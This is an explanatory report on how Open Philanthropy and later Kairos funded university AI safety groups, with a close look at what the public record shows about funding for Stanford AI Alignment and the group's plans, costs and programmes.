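# Open Philanthropy's funding of Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA)

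## How Open Philanthropy paid for student groups

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) is a Stanford student group that tries to move students into AI safety careers and build a campus community around AI alignment, the work of making advanced AI systems act as intended. It began in spring 2022, when the organisers of Stanford's effective altruism group split it off from their own, according to SAIA's *The Tree of Life*.

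Until July 2025, the main programme that paid the people who run such groups belonged to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of its money. They had given over $4 billion by the time of the renaming, while other donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A main reason for the new name was that the grantmaker wanted to work with more outside donors.

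One of Open Philanthropy's teams works on capacity building, which means making grants to increase the number and skill of people working on global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics, rather than to pay for particular pieces of research. One example is *Global Challenges Project General Support* (2024), a $496,000 grant for student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. The same team funded student groups.

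### The University Organizer Fellowship

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had earlier paid campus organisers. CEA is a charity that supports groups devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. It ended its paid programmes at selected universities in 2022. In *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, the head of its groups team admitted trying to serve too many kinds of group at once. In a January 2022 survey, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's services 4.2 out of 7 on average, and other organisations' services 5.1. CEA had split its own services into finer items, which may have lowered its score. CEA referred organisers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, as did the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) when it stopped most of its university funding.

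Bergal and Zabel, two members of Open Philanthropy's staff, presented the University Organizer Fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022. Students and non-students at any university in the world could apply for funding to work on a group part-time or full-time. Groups could focus on subjects including effective altruism, AI safety, forecasting, rationality and longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now. A related programme, the Century Fellowship, offered a few people two years of support at $100,000 or more a year and was partly intended for strong full-time organisers. By December 2024 Open Philanthropy described the University Organizer Fellowship's scope as preventing global catastrophic risks, and listed AI first.

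The rates changed more than the scope did. The table gives the American figures.

| Period | Undergraduate organisers | Other organisers | Group expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the August 2022 launch | $45,000–80,000 a year full-time, less in proportion for part-time work | $60,000–95,000 a year on the same basis | Commonly $2,000–40,000 a year |
| In force in December 2024 | $21–27 an hour part-time | $25–32 an hour part-time | Commonly $2,000–40,000 a year |
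| Applications from 1 January 2025 | No stipend | Graduate students, $25–32 an hour | Commonly $2,000–10,000 a year, more for some larger groups |

The annual salaries that Open Philanthropy first quoted overstate what most recipients earned, because most grants went to people working fifteen hours a week or less. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the undergraduate range works out to $22.50 to $40 an hour. The later hourly rates left the bottom of that range roughly unchanged and cut the top by about a third. An undergraduate working fifteen hours a week for thirty weeks at the later rates would have received between $9,450 and $12,150. By then, full-time organisers started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, with up to a quarter more for work that needed technical expertise and $10,000 a year towards health insurance.

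Open Philanthropy paid the stipend as a grant to the individual, generally in one lump sum based on the hours the person expected to work. Fellows were neither employees nor contractors. They could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning, for instance by reading machine learning papers. A group's leader could also request money to pay helpers who worked less than ten hours a week; anyone working more had to apply separately.

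Groups could apply separately for expenses, such as food and supplies for events, even if no one in the group sought a stipend. Both kinds of funding came through the same programme, but a group might have had a generous budget and unpaid leaders, or paid leaders and little money for expenses.

Applicants first filled in a form stating their intended role and hours, any relevant experience, and, if they were requesting expenses, the group's plans for the term and what the money would buy. References were optional. Applicants also had to agree to read CEA's guidance on members' wellbeing, with further reading if they were planning an overnight event. Open Philanthropy might then ask those who passed an initial screen to answer more questions in writing or on video, or to talk to a member of staff. It aimed to decide within six weeks and did not pay for work already done.

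Bergal said the staff looked above all for organisers who were truth-seeking and open-minded, and who had a strong understanding of the group's subject or at least an honest sense of what they didn't know. Organisers also had to be socially skilled enough not to put people off, which Bergal described as a low bar. Ambition was only a bonus. Bergal thought an energetic organiser with a weak grasp of the ideas could do more harm than a sluggish one, by misrepresenting the ideas to more people. Bergal also preferred a small core of members having serious discussions to a large mailing list.

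By the time of the announcement, the programme had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly, or about 60%. Bergal was willing to relax the standards on truth-seeking and understanding for people in purely operational roles, for people whose stronger colleagues wanted them on the team, and for groups far from any existing community, which Stanford was not.

### Why fund groups on AI safety at all

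The older model was to introduce students to effective altruism and expect some of them to become interested in AI through its philosophy. Zabel, who wrote the part of the announcement on aims, doubted that anyone starting afresh would choose this approach. Someone newly convinced that transformative AI might arrive soon and might be dangerous would just tell the relevant people. Requiring them first to accept a chain of moral reasoning about future generations seemed "niche and overly conjunctive", meaning that too many separate steps all had to succeed. Most people already think human extinction would be very bad and want to prevent it without being taught a moral theory.

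Some of the other reasons were more practical. Groups tend to be best when their organisers know and love the subject, and organisers have different interests. Students associate effective altruism with cost-effectiveness and the global poor, which makes it awkward to pay undergraduates well. Good pay would be easier to explain in an AI safety group, since the field is close to a highly paid industry. There were also few groups of this kind in 2022 (Bergal named the Harvard AI Safety Team as a promising one), so Open Philanthropy would at least learn something by funding some.

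The evidence offered for student groups in general came from Open Philanthropy's own survey of people working on projects it rated highly. Respondents divided the credit for their career path among sources connected with effective altruism. They gave 6 to 7 per cent to effective altruism groups, and two-thirds to three-quarters of that went to student groups, or about 4 to 5 per cent of the total. This is a respectable share for clubs run largely by undergraduates, but it relies on respondents' memories and covers only effective altruism groups. Specialist AI safety groups had almost no track record to survey, and Zabel reasonably presented the funding for them as an experiment.

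Zabel also wrote that raising an organiser's rate from $20 to $35 an hour would be cost-effective "from our perspective", other risks aside, if it made a university 5 percentage points more likely to end up with a very strong group instead of a middling one. A middling group might have less than half as many strong members. For one organiser working 450 hours a year, the raise costs $6,750, so at those odds the funder would pay $135,000 for each additional very strong group. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a few more committed students, and Open Philanthropy kept its estimates of that value private, describing them as rough and partly sensitive. The 5-point increase was an illustration, and Zabel was not sure the programme would achieve it.

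Both writers worried that generous pay might attract people who did not share the funder's goals to work whose results are hard to check, and that it might look frivolous. They were also concerned that the team was short of staff and had set aside less capacity for groups than CEA had. Bergal added that the bar for funding might turn out to have been too high or too low.

One reader commented beneath the announcement that the criteria didn't require organisers to care about their group's purpose, so a friendly, hardworking philosopher with no interest in behaving better than other people would qualify. Bergal agreed and added the requirement.

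One reader asked about student leaders of eighteen or nineteen, newly in charge, who would feel it presumptuous or even wrong to ask for pay for altruistic work, though they might be the people for whom the money made a difference. Bergal replied that anyone organising for more than five hours a semester should strongly consider applying, including people who would have done the same activities as volunteers. Bergal thought that pay generally improved the quality of the work and showed other students that organising did not demand great sacrifices. Another commenter, a student in Singapore, had known organisers to work more than forty hours a week unpaid. The student thought people were usually too squeamish about money, because without pay, competent people leave for the first part-time job that comes along.

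Bergal's reply shows that Open Philanthropy knowingly encouraged applications from people who would have organised anyway, so the hours it paid for overestimate the hours its funding added.

### The programme's end, and Kairos

Open Philanthropy began to scale back its funding of student groups on 10 December 2024. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that effective altruism groups would have to apply to CEA from the new year, as they had before 2022. AI safety groups would still apply to Open Philanthropy, but new undergraduate applicants in any subject would get no stipends. Graduate organisers kept their stipends, which Rose had overlooked in the announcement and corrected in January 2025.

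Open Philanthropy passed the effective altruism groups on to CEA mostly because small grants to student groups take a lot of attention to do well, and CEA already ran retreats and mentoring for the same people. The decision on stipends was harder. Open Philanthropy (2024) had surveyed organisers it funded and found that stipends raised their motivation, their hours and their own estimate of their effectiveness. The effect was "not enormous, but it was substantive". Some could not have organised at all without the money. The same surveys showed that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, and that some organisers avoided mentioning them. Rose concluded that students who already had unconventional ideas to explain should not also have to defend their pay.

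This is the best public evidence on what the stipends did, and it is still organisers reporting on themselves to their funder.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in the same community, objected that a funder wastes more money by giving up a cost-effective grant to look frugal, and that people respect consistent principles more than managed appearances. Others replied that a grant's cost-effectiveness includes its effect on the group's reputation, particularly when the group exists to win people over, and that getting more work from a paid student than from a volunteer does not show that the extra work is worth the money. Their reasoning is stronger, but nobody in the exchange could settle the question without cost figures. Another commenter asked for an exception for students in financial need, since unpaid organising is a career step that richer students can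 more easily afford, but Rose's January correction did not include one.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the programme altogether and passed most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 to bring people into the field. Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason as before, which was that organisers benefit from active support and a small specialist organisation could provide more of it. It added that its view of the value of student groups had not changed.

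Kairos was already a grantee. Good Ventures lists an $886,285 grant to it for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support* dates the grant to October 2024, nine months before the handover, when Open Philanthropy was still paying the groups' expenses itself. The stated purpose does not include budgets for groups to spend. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the sum as the cost of the programme Kairos later took on, or to divide it among universities.

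Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) described the replacement, the Pathfinder Fellowship, in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* on 22 July. Each group received an initial $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget that its organisers drew up with a mentor, an experienced organiser from elsewhere. Selected graduate students could receive a stipend. Kairos promised to keep the bar for entry and the amount of funding similar to before. Experienced organisers who did not need a mentor could instead apply for Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants* and get an answer within a month.

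Open Philanthropy used to pay expense funding into an organiser's bank account. Under Pathfinder, a group with no legal entity instead gets a card with a spending limit from its fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). This saves students some trouble with their taxes. It also puts two organisations between the original donor and the group, so the group's spending since mid-2025 may not appear in the donor's records as a grant to that group.

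The terms for 2026 were close to those of the first year. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) listed mentorship, stipends open to graduate students, and group funding for anything from computing power to speaker events. Applicants had to be leading or founding an AI safety group and be able to explain the main risks to a beginner. For the autumn round, Kairos set a deadline of 28 July and promised decisions by 3 August (*Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, 2026). Each organiser had to apply individually and record two answers, and Kairos made most decisions without a call.

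Coefficient Giving has meanwhile become a much larger backer of the intermediary. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from it over two years for a range of work that includes student groups, but did not say how much would go to them. Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and Kairos now planned to start groups at more top universities and to pay regional organisers who would each serve several. One reader asked how Kairos would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. The organiser of another university group replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, and that safety is so neglected that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it. The reader was not persuaded, and wanted a robust programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making matters worse.

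## What the public record shows for Stanford

Searches have turned up no published Open Philanthropy grant that names SAIA, either directly or through a fiscal sponsor, and none from 2025 or 2026 under the name Coefficient Giving. Those searches did not cover the whole grants database, so such a grant may exist. The University Organizer Fellowship also paid individuals, so money could have reached SAIA's organisers without a grant in the group's name. This probably happened, since SAIA's founder, Gabriel Mukobi, seems to have held an Open Philanthropy grant for this kind of work in 2023, though the amount is unknown.

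### Stanford's entry in the fellowship total

Open Philanthropy published the fellowship's grants as a single sum of about $5,873,322, recommended to organisers between 2022 and April 2024. It also listed places where it had supported groups, but gave no amount for any of them. The list includes "Stanford University", with a separate entry for Stanford Law School.

The list has 122 entries, averaging about $48,000 each. Five universities (Cambridge, Durham, Edinburgh, Maastricht and Manchester) appear twice under slightly different names, but merging the duplicates only raises the average to about $50,000. The average is no guide to Stanford's share, because awards varied widely in size and Open Philanthropy has not published how many people at Stanford received the fellowship or how long they held it. At the 2022 rates, a part-time undergraduate might have received about $10,000 a year and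 a full-time one $80,000, before any group expenses. One entry might cover a single student's part-time stipend, and another might cover several organisers over two years.

Even an exact figure for Stanford would leave SAIA's share uncertain. The fellowship also paid for effective altruism groups, and Stanford Effective Altruism is a separate, very active group that sometimes runs AI safety events with SAIA. SAIA's founder, Gabriel Mukobi, listed himself as co-president of both groups in an online profile from his undergraduate years. A grant to him could have paid for work on either group, or on both in unrecorded proportions. Open Philanthropy named the group in a few entries, such as the one for AI Safety Groningen, but it didn't do so for Stanford.

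The total also leaves out the fellowship's last fifteen months. It covers at most SAIA's first two academic years, and it would not include anything SAIA may have received through Kairos since July 2025.

### Evidence that SAIA received money

The most direct evidence is informal interview notes on a public page of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets. The interviewer was considering whether to fund a research project by "Gabe" (Mukobi), who had started Stanford AI Alignment and was beginning a master's degree at Stanford. The interviewer wrote, "Currently on a OpenPhil fieldbuilding grant". He had previously held a field-building grant from EAIF. Field-building means recruiting and training people for a field, which is what SAIA was set up to do. The notes are undated, but Mukobi finished his undergraduate degree in June 2023, so the interview probably took place that summer or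 autumn.

The interviewer recorded no amounts, and it is unclear whether the Open Philanthropy grant paid for Mukobi's time, the group's expenses or both. This was his first application for research funding, so the two earlier grants were presumably for organising. He also said he was by then doing less effective altruism and more AI safety, which makes SAIA the likelier beneficiary. He had little reason to invent a current grant, since the prospective funder could easily check it.

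The mention of EAIF also fits SAIA's own plans. In 2022 the group expected its costs to fall well within the range of a standard EAIF grant, so its first outside money may have come from EAIF, with Open Philanthropy taking over later. However, the plan shows only what SAIA intended, and Mukobi added a note in June 2023 that the group had diverged from it significantly. SAIA's Effective Altruism Forum profile describes the group's mission without naming a funder.

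The Washington Post also linked Open Philanthropy's money to a Stanford student group, in a July 2023 article by Nitasha Tiku that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had helped support dozens of AI safety clubs in the past year, including one sponsored by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a programme led by two members of Stanford's academic staff. Tiku did not name the club in that passage but almost certainly meant SAIA, because much of the article follows Mukobi and SAIA, and it mentions no other AI safety club at Stanford.

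The meaning of "helped support" is less clear. It might refer to a stipend, an expenses grant or money passed on by SERI. Elsewhere in the article, Tiku wrote that about twenty campuses had new AI safety groups, many led by students on the fellowship. That is hard to reconcile with dozens of supported clubs, so the sentence about Stanford may loosely describe the programme as a whole. Tiku also interviewed Mukobi, so the article and the interview notes may both rely on his account.

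Open Philanthropy had a chance to correct the article. Aaron Gertler, a member of its staff, commented on the forum thread *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, which Lizka (2023) started, that Open Philanthropy had spoken with Tiku before publication. Gertler then qualified several of the figures:

- Tiku had reported pay of up to $80,000 a year for undergraduate leaders, which Gertler said only a student taking a gap year to organise full-time in an expensive city might get.
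- Tiku had reported up to $100,000 a year for group expenses. Gertler said nearly all groups had much lower budgets, and gave one American organiser's as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat, or $7,500 in all.
- Tiku had written that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent to work on the danger. Gertler said this was roughly its total spending on AI over eight years, if that included its wider work on effective altruism and existential risk. Less than 5 per cent had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which would be under $25 million for every campus together.

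Gertler did not dispute the statement about the Stanford club. Just after praising the groups Open Philanthropy had funded, Gertler recommended SAIA's website and introductory syllabus, but only as examples of what people in the article were working on. This is weak evidence that SAIA was a grantee. Gertler was correcting figures, and might not have bothered to correct an imprecise sentence about one club.

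Another grant went to Mukobi personally, not to SAIA, and was not made by Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the same organisation as EAIF, awarded him $40,680 towards nine months of tuition for his master's degree from September 2023, according to *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh et al., 2024). The fund's managers cited his founding and leadership of SAIA as evidence of his ability, but the money was for his studies and his research on technical AI governance. He graduated three months early and did not need all of it.

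### Grants to others at Stanford

Open Philanthropy has given millions of dollars to other people at Stanford, and some of the grants have purposes close to SAIA's. The recipient easiest to confuse with SAIA is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who has studied nuclear war and climate change, taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". Their first grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, was for student research and a speaker series. A much larger grant for SERI followed, which would also pay for student fellowships, career development and faculty support, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Good Ventures later listed another grant to SERI for general support, meaning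 the money was not tied to one project.

SAIA is connected to SERI. In its 2022 plan, SAIA hoped to become a child organisation of SERI or of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a research group, and to benefit from the parent's reputation and contacts. Tiku's report that SERI sponsored a student group suggests that something like this happened. But a university programme can sponsor a club without funding it, for example by lending its name or a room, and no published account shows that SERI passed any of its Open Philanthropy money to SAIA. SERI's two-year grant from January 2021 was mostly over before SAIA's first full academic year began. The general support grant is a more plausible source because SERI could choose how to use it, but that is only a possibility.

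All but one of the other grants in the table went to faculty research. The exception was for the law school's effective altruism group and appears in Open Philanthropy's *Associated Students of Stanford University — Stanford Law School EA Group*. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* covers the earlier of two grants for Liang, a computer science professor.

| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Date | Documented link to SAIA | Source |
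|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luby and Edwards, student education (SERI's forerunner) | $250,000 | December 2019 | None; SAIA did not yet exist | Open Philanthropy |
| SERI, student education | $1,500,000 over two years | January 2021 | SERI reportedly sponsored SAIA; no transfer of this money shown | Good Ventures |
| SERI, general support | $630,000 | After January 2021; exact date unconfirmed | SERI reportedly sponsored SAIA; no transfer of this money shown | Open Philanthropy |
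| Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri, AI alignment research | $153,820 | Unconfirmed | None found | Open Philanthropy |
| Percy Liang, AI safety research | $1,337,600 over four years | May 2017 | None; SAIA did not yet exist | Open Philanthropy |
| Percy Liang, AI safety research | $1,500,000 over three years | After 2017; exact date unconfirmed | None found | Open Philanthropy |
| Law school effective altruism group | $10,000 over two years | August 2022 | None found | Open Philanthropy |

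The students supported by the research grants were doing research with a professor, while SAIA's job is to find students and interest them in the field. The grants can still look like funding for a student group because Open Philanthropy gave some of the same reasons for them. For instance, it hoped that Liang's work would build a "pipeline" of younger researchers. The 2017 grant supported about three graduate students, and Viteri was also a student.

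The law school grant is small, but it is the closest parallel to a possible grant to SAIA. Open Philanthropy paid it to the Associated Students of Stanford University for a speaker series and other community building. Longterm Wiki's *Associated Students of Stanford University — Stanford Law School EA Group* dates it to August 2022, a few months after SAIA began, so Open Philanthropy could make named grants to Stanford student groups at the time. The law school is also on the fellowship list, so a named grant did not rule out fellowship money at the same school, though Open Philanthropy may have counted the $10,000 in both places. The lack of a similar grant for SAIA makes it slightly less likely that SAIA received money this way, but no less likely that Mukobi received a grant as an individual.

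Someone searching by subject could mistake several other grants for SAIA funding. In January 2020, two years before SAIA began, Open Philanthropy granted $6,500 for a seminar led by Professor Dorsa Sadigh (*Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar*). Liang received $25,000 in March 2017 to plan the larger project. The more recent grants to the university that Open Philanthropy lists include $2,937,000 for a test of how well AI agents carry out cybersecurity tasks, $880,000 for a test of how well they generate research ideas, and $165,000 for a summer course on the economics of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy also listed $120,000 for a workshop on AI's economic effects. Together with the grants in the table, these total about $9.5 million, and SAIA is not the named recipient of any of them.

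BERI's grants need similar care because it is now a fiscal sponsor for student groups. In June 2022 it received $400,000 to help SERI run summer fellowships that matched students with mentors, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reproduces the description of a March 2021 grant of $210,000 for stipends in the same programme. That grant came a year before SAIA existed.

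Good Ventures publishes entries for grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so the same $1,500,000 for SERI appears on both organisations' websites. Adding up Stanford's grants from both sites would count that money twice.

### The groups at Harvard and MIT

Open Philanthropy's support for two similar groups near Boston is much easier to follow because it made named grants for them to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), an organisation that runs AI safety outreach and education. One grant of $143,751 paid for MIT AI Alignment to rent office space, according to Open Philanthropy. Another of $612,470 covered the same group's operating costs and office, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — General Support for MIT AI Alignment* dates it to December 2023. A grant of $1,170,000 in October 2024 was for the operating costs of both the MIT group and Harvard's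 AI Safety Student Team, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups*.

These three grants total $1,926,221, about a third of what the fellowship had recommended by April 2024 for all the places on its list. The Boston funding also includes Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — AI Safety Field Building* grant of $387,741, which was partly for the Harvard and MIT groups. Open Philanthropy also recommended $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students and $151,678 for office space for the Harvard project. All six grants total just over $3 million, though some of the $387,741 was for CBAI's other work.

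Part of the contrast with Stanford comes from how the grants are recorded. CBAI could receive a large grant, rent an office and pay a group's running costs, and each grant to it has a title and a stated purpose. A fellowship grant to a student is reported only as part of a combined total. The fellowship list is also an unreliable guide to who received support. MIT is missing despite the large sums for its group, and Open Philanthropy wrote that its support "included" the places listed, so there may be others. Harvard is on the list, so organisers there may have received money beyond the grants to CBAI.

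The difference in funding may still be real. The fellowship's usual expense budgets were far too small for an office like MIT's. Support for SAIA on the Boston scale would probably have required a named grant to SAIA or to an organisation acting for it, and a grant of that size would be fairly hard to miss. SAIA therefore more likely received modest fellowship money than a Boston-sized budget. The main reason for doubt is SERI's general support grant, which SERI could have used to pay for some of SAIA's work without a separate grant from Open Philanthropy.

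## What Stanford AI Alignment does and what it costs

Even a modest grant could have gone a long way at SAIA, because the group's plans depended mainly on a few students' time.

### The split from Stanford Effective Altruism

In the year before the split, Stanford Effective Altruism ran more and more activities about AI. According to Mukobi, it invited speakers on AI to its open Monday dinners, held a party to watch Rob Miles's videos on AI safety, and ran a reading group on alignment. It also spent a weekend on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. When the organisers emailed student lists about a dinner speaker on alignment, many people they had never met came. The club's core members asked for more events like this.

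The new faces were also a bad sign, because the club's usual outreach had apparently missed them. Some had heard of its introductory course on effective altruism and decided not to apply. Core members had read and discussed enough to think AI was the most pressing problem, but did not feel they had the skills or opportunities to do anything about it. Some people complained that the club seemed to leave no room for other causes.

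In spring 2022 the organisers moved most of the AI activities to a new group, unofficial at first, which could recruit students without mentioning effective altruism. Zabel published a similar case for separate AI safety groups that August, too late to have prompted the split.

### Mukobi's plan for the first year

That summer Mukobi published a plan for the 2022–23 academic year and said he had moderate confidence in it. He credited much of it to organisers at Georgia Tech and Harvard who had been testing similar ideas.

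The plan makes seven assumptions. AI alignment is short of talented people. Universities have many students who would suit the field, in governance, security and operations as well as research. Many of those students are not working on alignment only because they have never come across it. Effective altruism groups are not the best way to reach them, since alignment work does not require an effective altruist outlook and parts of that outlook put some people off. Interested students often lack skills, confidence or a mentor, and career guides and regular support can provide much of this. One-to-one meetings are a good way to advance a student's career. People get more done when they have promised one another to meet specific goals.

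The assumption that students had not come across the problem was the first to become outdated. The Anchorage Daily News reported that by May 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to warn about the technology, Mukobi was hearing students discuss AI safety in the halls of the computer science building. As more people already know about the problem, a group like SAIA has to justify itself more by what it does for them after they learn about it.

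Mukobi wanted to begin each quarter by emailing school-wide lists and student groups on AI, policy and entrepreneurship, and by appearing briefly at the start of classes. The aim was to bring students to an hour-long introductory session with free food and books. After a talk of about twenty minutes and a group discussion, the organisers would show some recent work and ask people to sign up for a reading group. All this had to happen in about the first two weeks, before students filled their schedules.

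A commenter on the plan saw a weakness in this timing because some students would hear of the group only halfway through a quarter. Mukobi, writing on the forum as GabeM, agreed and said this had happened to other Stanford clubs. He said he would offer latecomers a place the following quarter, with meetings and suggested reading in the meantime, and might let those who had already read a little join a group partway through. He doubted that a delay of one ten-week quarter mattered much, since students needed years of courses and research anyway.

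The reading group would by default follow the technical version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used course on alignment, but students could follow the governance version if they thought it would suit them better. The group would also test students' interest. Mukobi expected many to find that they did not want to work in the field, and he did not consider that a failure. He was more worried about losing promising people who were busy or bored, or who felt out of place. To keep them, organisers would group students with similar backgrounds, send reminders a day or two before each meeting, and have everyone write a question about the reading in a shared spreadsheet. Students who had already read a lot could skip the reading group.

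Those who finished it, were still interested and seemed promising to the organisers would become core members. Mukobi promised them "everything we can to get you an impactful job in AI alignment". They would meet one-to-one, weekly or less often, with an organiser or someone working in the field. The main fixed commitment would be a weekly coworking session, where they would work on their own projects and tell the others what they intended to finish. There would also be study groups for relevant Stanford classes, and workshops and retreats by invitation. Mukobi hoped members would do useful work while still students, such as running safety experiments or researching policy.

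The last part of the plan was a network of alumni and professionals who would mentor members, speak at events and share job openings. Mukobi said less about how to build this network. The organisers' work with a member would mostly stop once that member left for a job.

His main measure of success was the number of students who went into alignment careers because of the group. He did not want to maximise that number alone, so he would also look at how skilled the students were after graduating, the strength of the community and the group's reputation on campus.

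Some people in the field thought alignment needed a few exceptional researchers more than a large number of good ones. Mukobi replied that wide outreach was how to find the exceptional ones, many of whom never heard of alignment and went into finance, technology or consulting. SAIA also risked training people who then made AI more powerful instead of safer. Mukobi hoped to prevent this by selecting safety-minded students before offering them much training. But like the organiser who later defended Kairos, he thought the group would be worthwhile even if it produced as many researchers who made AI more powerful as researchers who made it safer. He added that only a small fraction of AI companies' research was good enough to make human-level AI arrive sooner.

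These two replies are in tension, because if SAIA finds exceptional students, they are the people most likely to do the small fraction of research that speeds things up. A lot therefore depends on the screening, which the plan leaves to a few student organisers' sense of who is promising.

### What the plan would have cost

Mukobi estimated that one organiser working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students, hold five half-hour meetings and organise one event. That would support 16 reading-group students and 5 core members. Four organisers could support 64 students and 20 core members, working a total of 1,200 hours over three ten-week quarters.

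The table prices those hours at the fellowship's 2022 undergraduate rates, $22.50 to $40 an hour. It is an illustration and not SAIA's budget.

| Item | Hours a week, one organiser | Hours a year, four organisers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reading groups | 4 | 480 | $10,800–19,200 |
| Five one-to-one meetings | 2.5 | 300 | $6,750–12,000 |
| One event | 3.5 | 420 | $9,450–16,800 |
| All organisers' time | 10 | 1,200 | $27,000–48,000 |
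| Group expenses | – | – | $7,500 |
| Total | – | – | $34,500–55,500 |

The plan lists the group's other costs without amounts: food and books for the introductory session, snacks for the reading groups, food for coworking, small rewards for keeping commitments, and guests' travel. The $7,500 is Gertler's figure for a typical American group and includes a retreat. If expenses fell within the fellowship's common range of $2,000 to $40,000, the total would be between $29,000 and $88,000.

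The hours are rough too. They leave out preparation before the quarter, when Mukobi expected most of the critical work to happen. On the other hand, four organisers each running a weekly event would hold four events a week, far more than the plan calls for.

Most of the organisers' time would go to a small number of students. If the reading groups took in new people every quarter, they would have 192 places a year. Each place would take 2.5 hours of an organiser's time, which would cost $56 to $100 in pay. If the events were all for core members, each core member would take 36 hours a year, or $810 to $1,440 in pay. Cutting the number of reading groups would therefore save little money and give the organisers fewer people to choose from.

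Mukobi argued that bringing just a few people a year into the field would justify the expense. If three people joined who otherwise wouldn't have, the total in the table would be $11,500 to $18,500 per person.

Under the rules for applications from January 2025, a funder would have paid much less for the same year of work. Four new undergraduate organisers would have worked their 1,200 hours unpaid. If one of the four had been a graduate student, that person's 300 hours would have cost $7,500 to $9,600.

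### What SAIA ran from 2022 to 2024

In a June 2023 note, Mukobi called the first academic year "quite successful" but did not say how it had differed from the plan. Press coverage and other groups' accounts show some of the differences.

In September 2022 he emailed Stanford's student lists about a student-led AI safety seminar that counted for course credit, according to the Anchorage Daily News. He had not mentioned credit for the reading group in his plan. The introductory session was thirty minutes long, shorter than he had planned, with free bubble tea. As planned, he left effective altruism out of the email. He contrasted a world free of disease and poverty with "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment".

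He wrote to the lists again in spring 2023, after the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. By then, SAIA had begun its second set of discussions, at introductory and intermediate levels. By July, 100 students had completed them. That is about half the 192 places in the worked example, and a good result for a new student-run group. It does not show how many people SAIA persuaded, because students could finish for the course credit without wanting a career in the field. The newspaper also did not report how many students had started.

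The introductory syllabus that Gertler recommended that July was SAIA's own, "Intro to AI Alignment". The group also gave away books. It stopped handing out *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, after an old racist message of his came to light in January 2023.

SAIA set up a Supervised Program in Alignment Research for students who had finished a reading group and wanted to try research. In spring 2023 the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students ran a programme based on it. The Berkeley organisers wrote in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC* (2023) that they had drawn heavily on materials from Mukobi and Aaron Scher and had also taken the name. They also held a weekend retreat with SAIA, where AI safety researchers gave talks and answered students' questions.

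Berkeley's first round had 12 supervising researchers and 38 participants, chosen from 96 applicants. One organiser did most of the administrative work. The organisers had not applied for funding, partly because they started late and partly because they had learned that similar student programmes couldn't get it, so they could not immediately reimburse participants for computing costs. Berkeley's figures don't indicate the size of SAIA's own programme, but they do show that students could run a fairly large research programme without a grant.

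In autumn 2023 the Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford groups ran SPAR together. The first wave had 18 projects, mostly in alignment research, according to *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*. The organisers arranged a separate wave for universities on the quarter system, such as Stanford. SPAR still listed the Stanford group as an organiser for a later round, which had applications due in mid-February and projects lasting at least three months.

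By summer 2024, a small separate team had taken over SPAR and was opening the programme to people outside universities (*Announcing SPAR Summer 2024*, 2024). SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, according to *Apply now to SPAR*. *SPAR Program* lists Kairos as the current host.

SPAR is probably the most lasting result of SAIA's first year. SAIA supplied the name and many of the materials, but it can't take credit for all 46 projects. The Berkeley organisers opened SPAR to students elsewhere, and most of its growth came after the student groups had handed it over.

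### Activity in 2025 and 2026

There is little dated evidence of SAIA's own activities after early 2024. Searches have turned up no attendance figures for 2025 or 2026. The group's forum profile lists "excellent research" among its aims but no upcoming events. These gaps are only weak evidence that SAIA has become less active, because the group has always recruited through campus mailing lists, which outsiders don't see.

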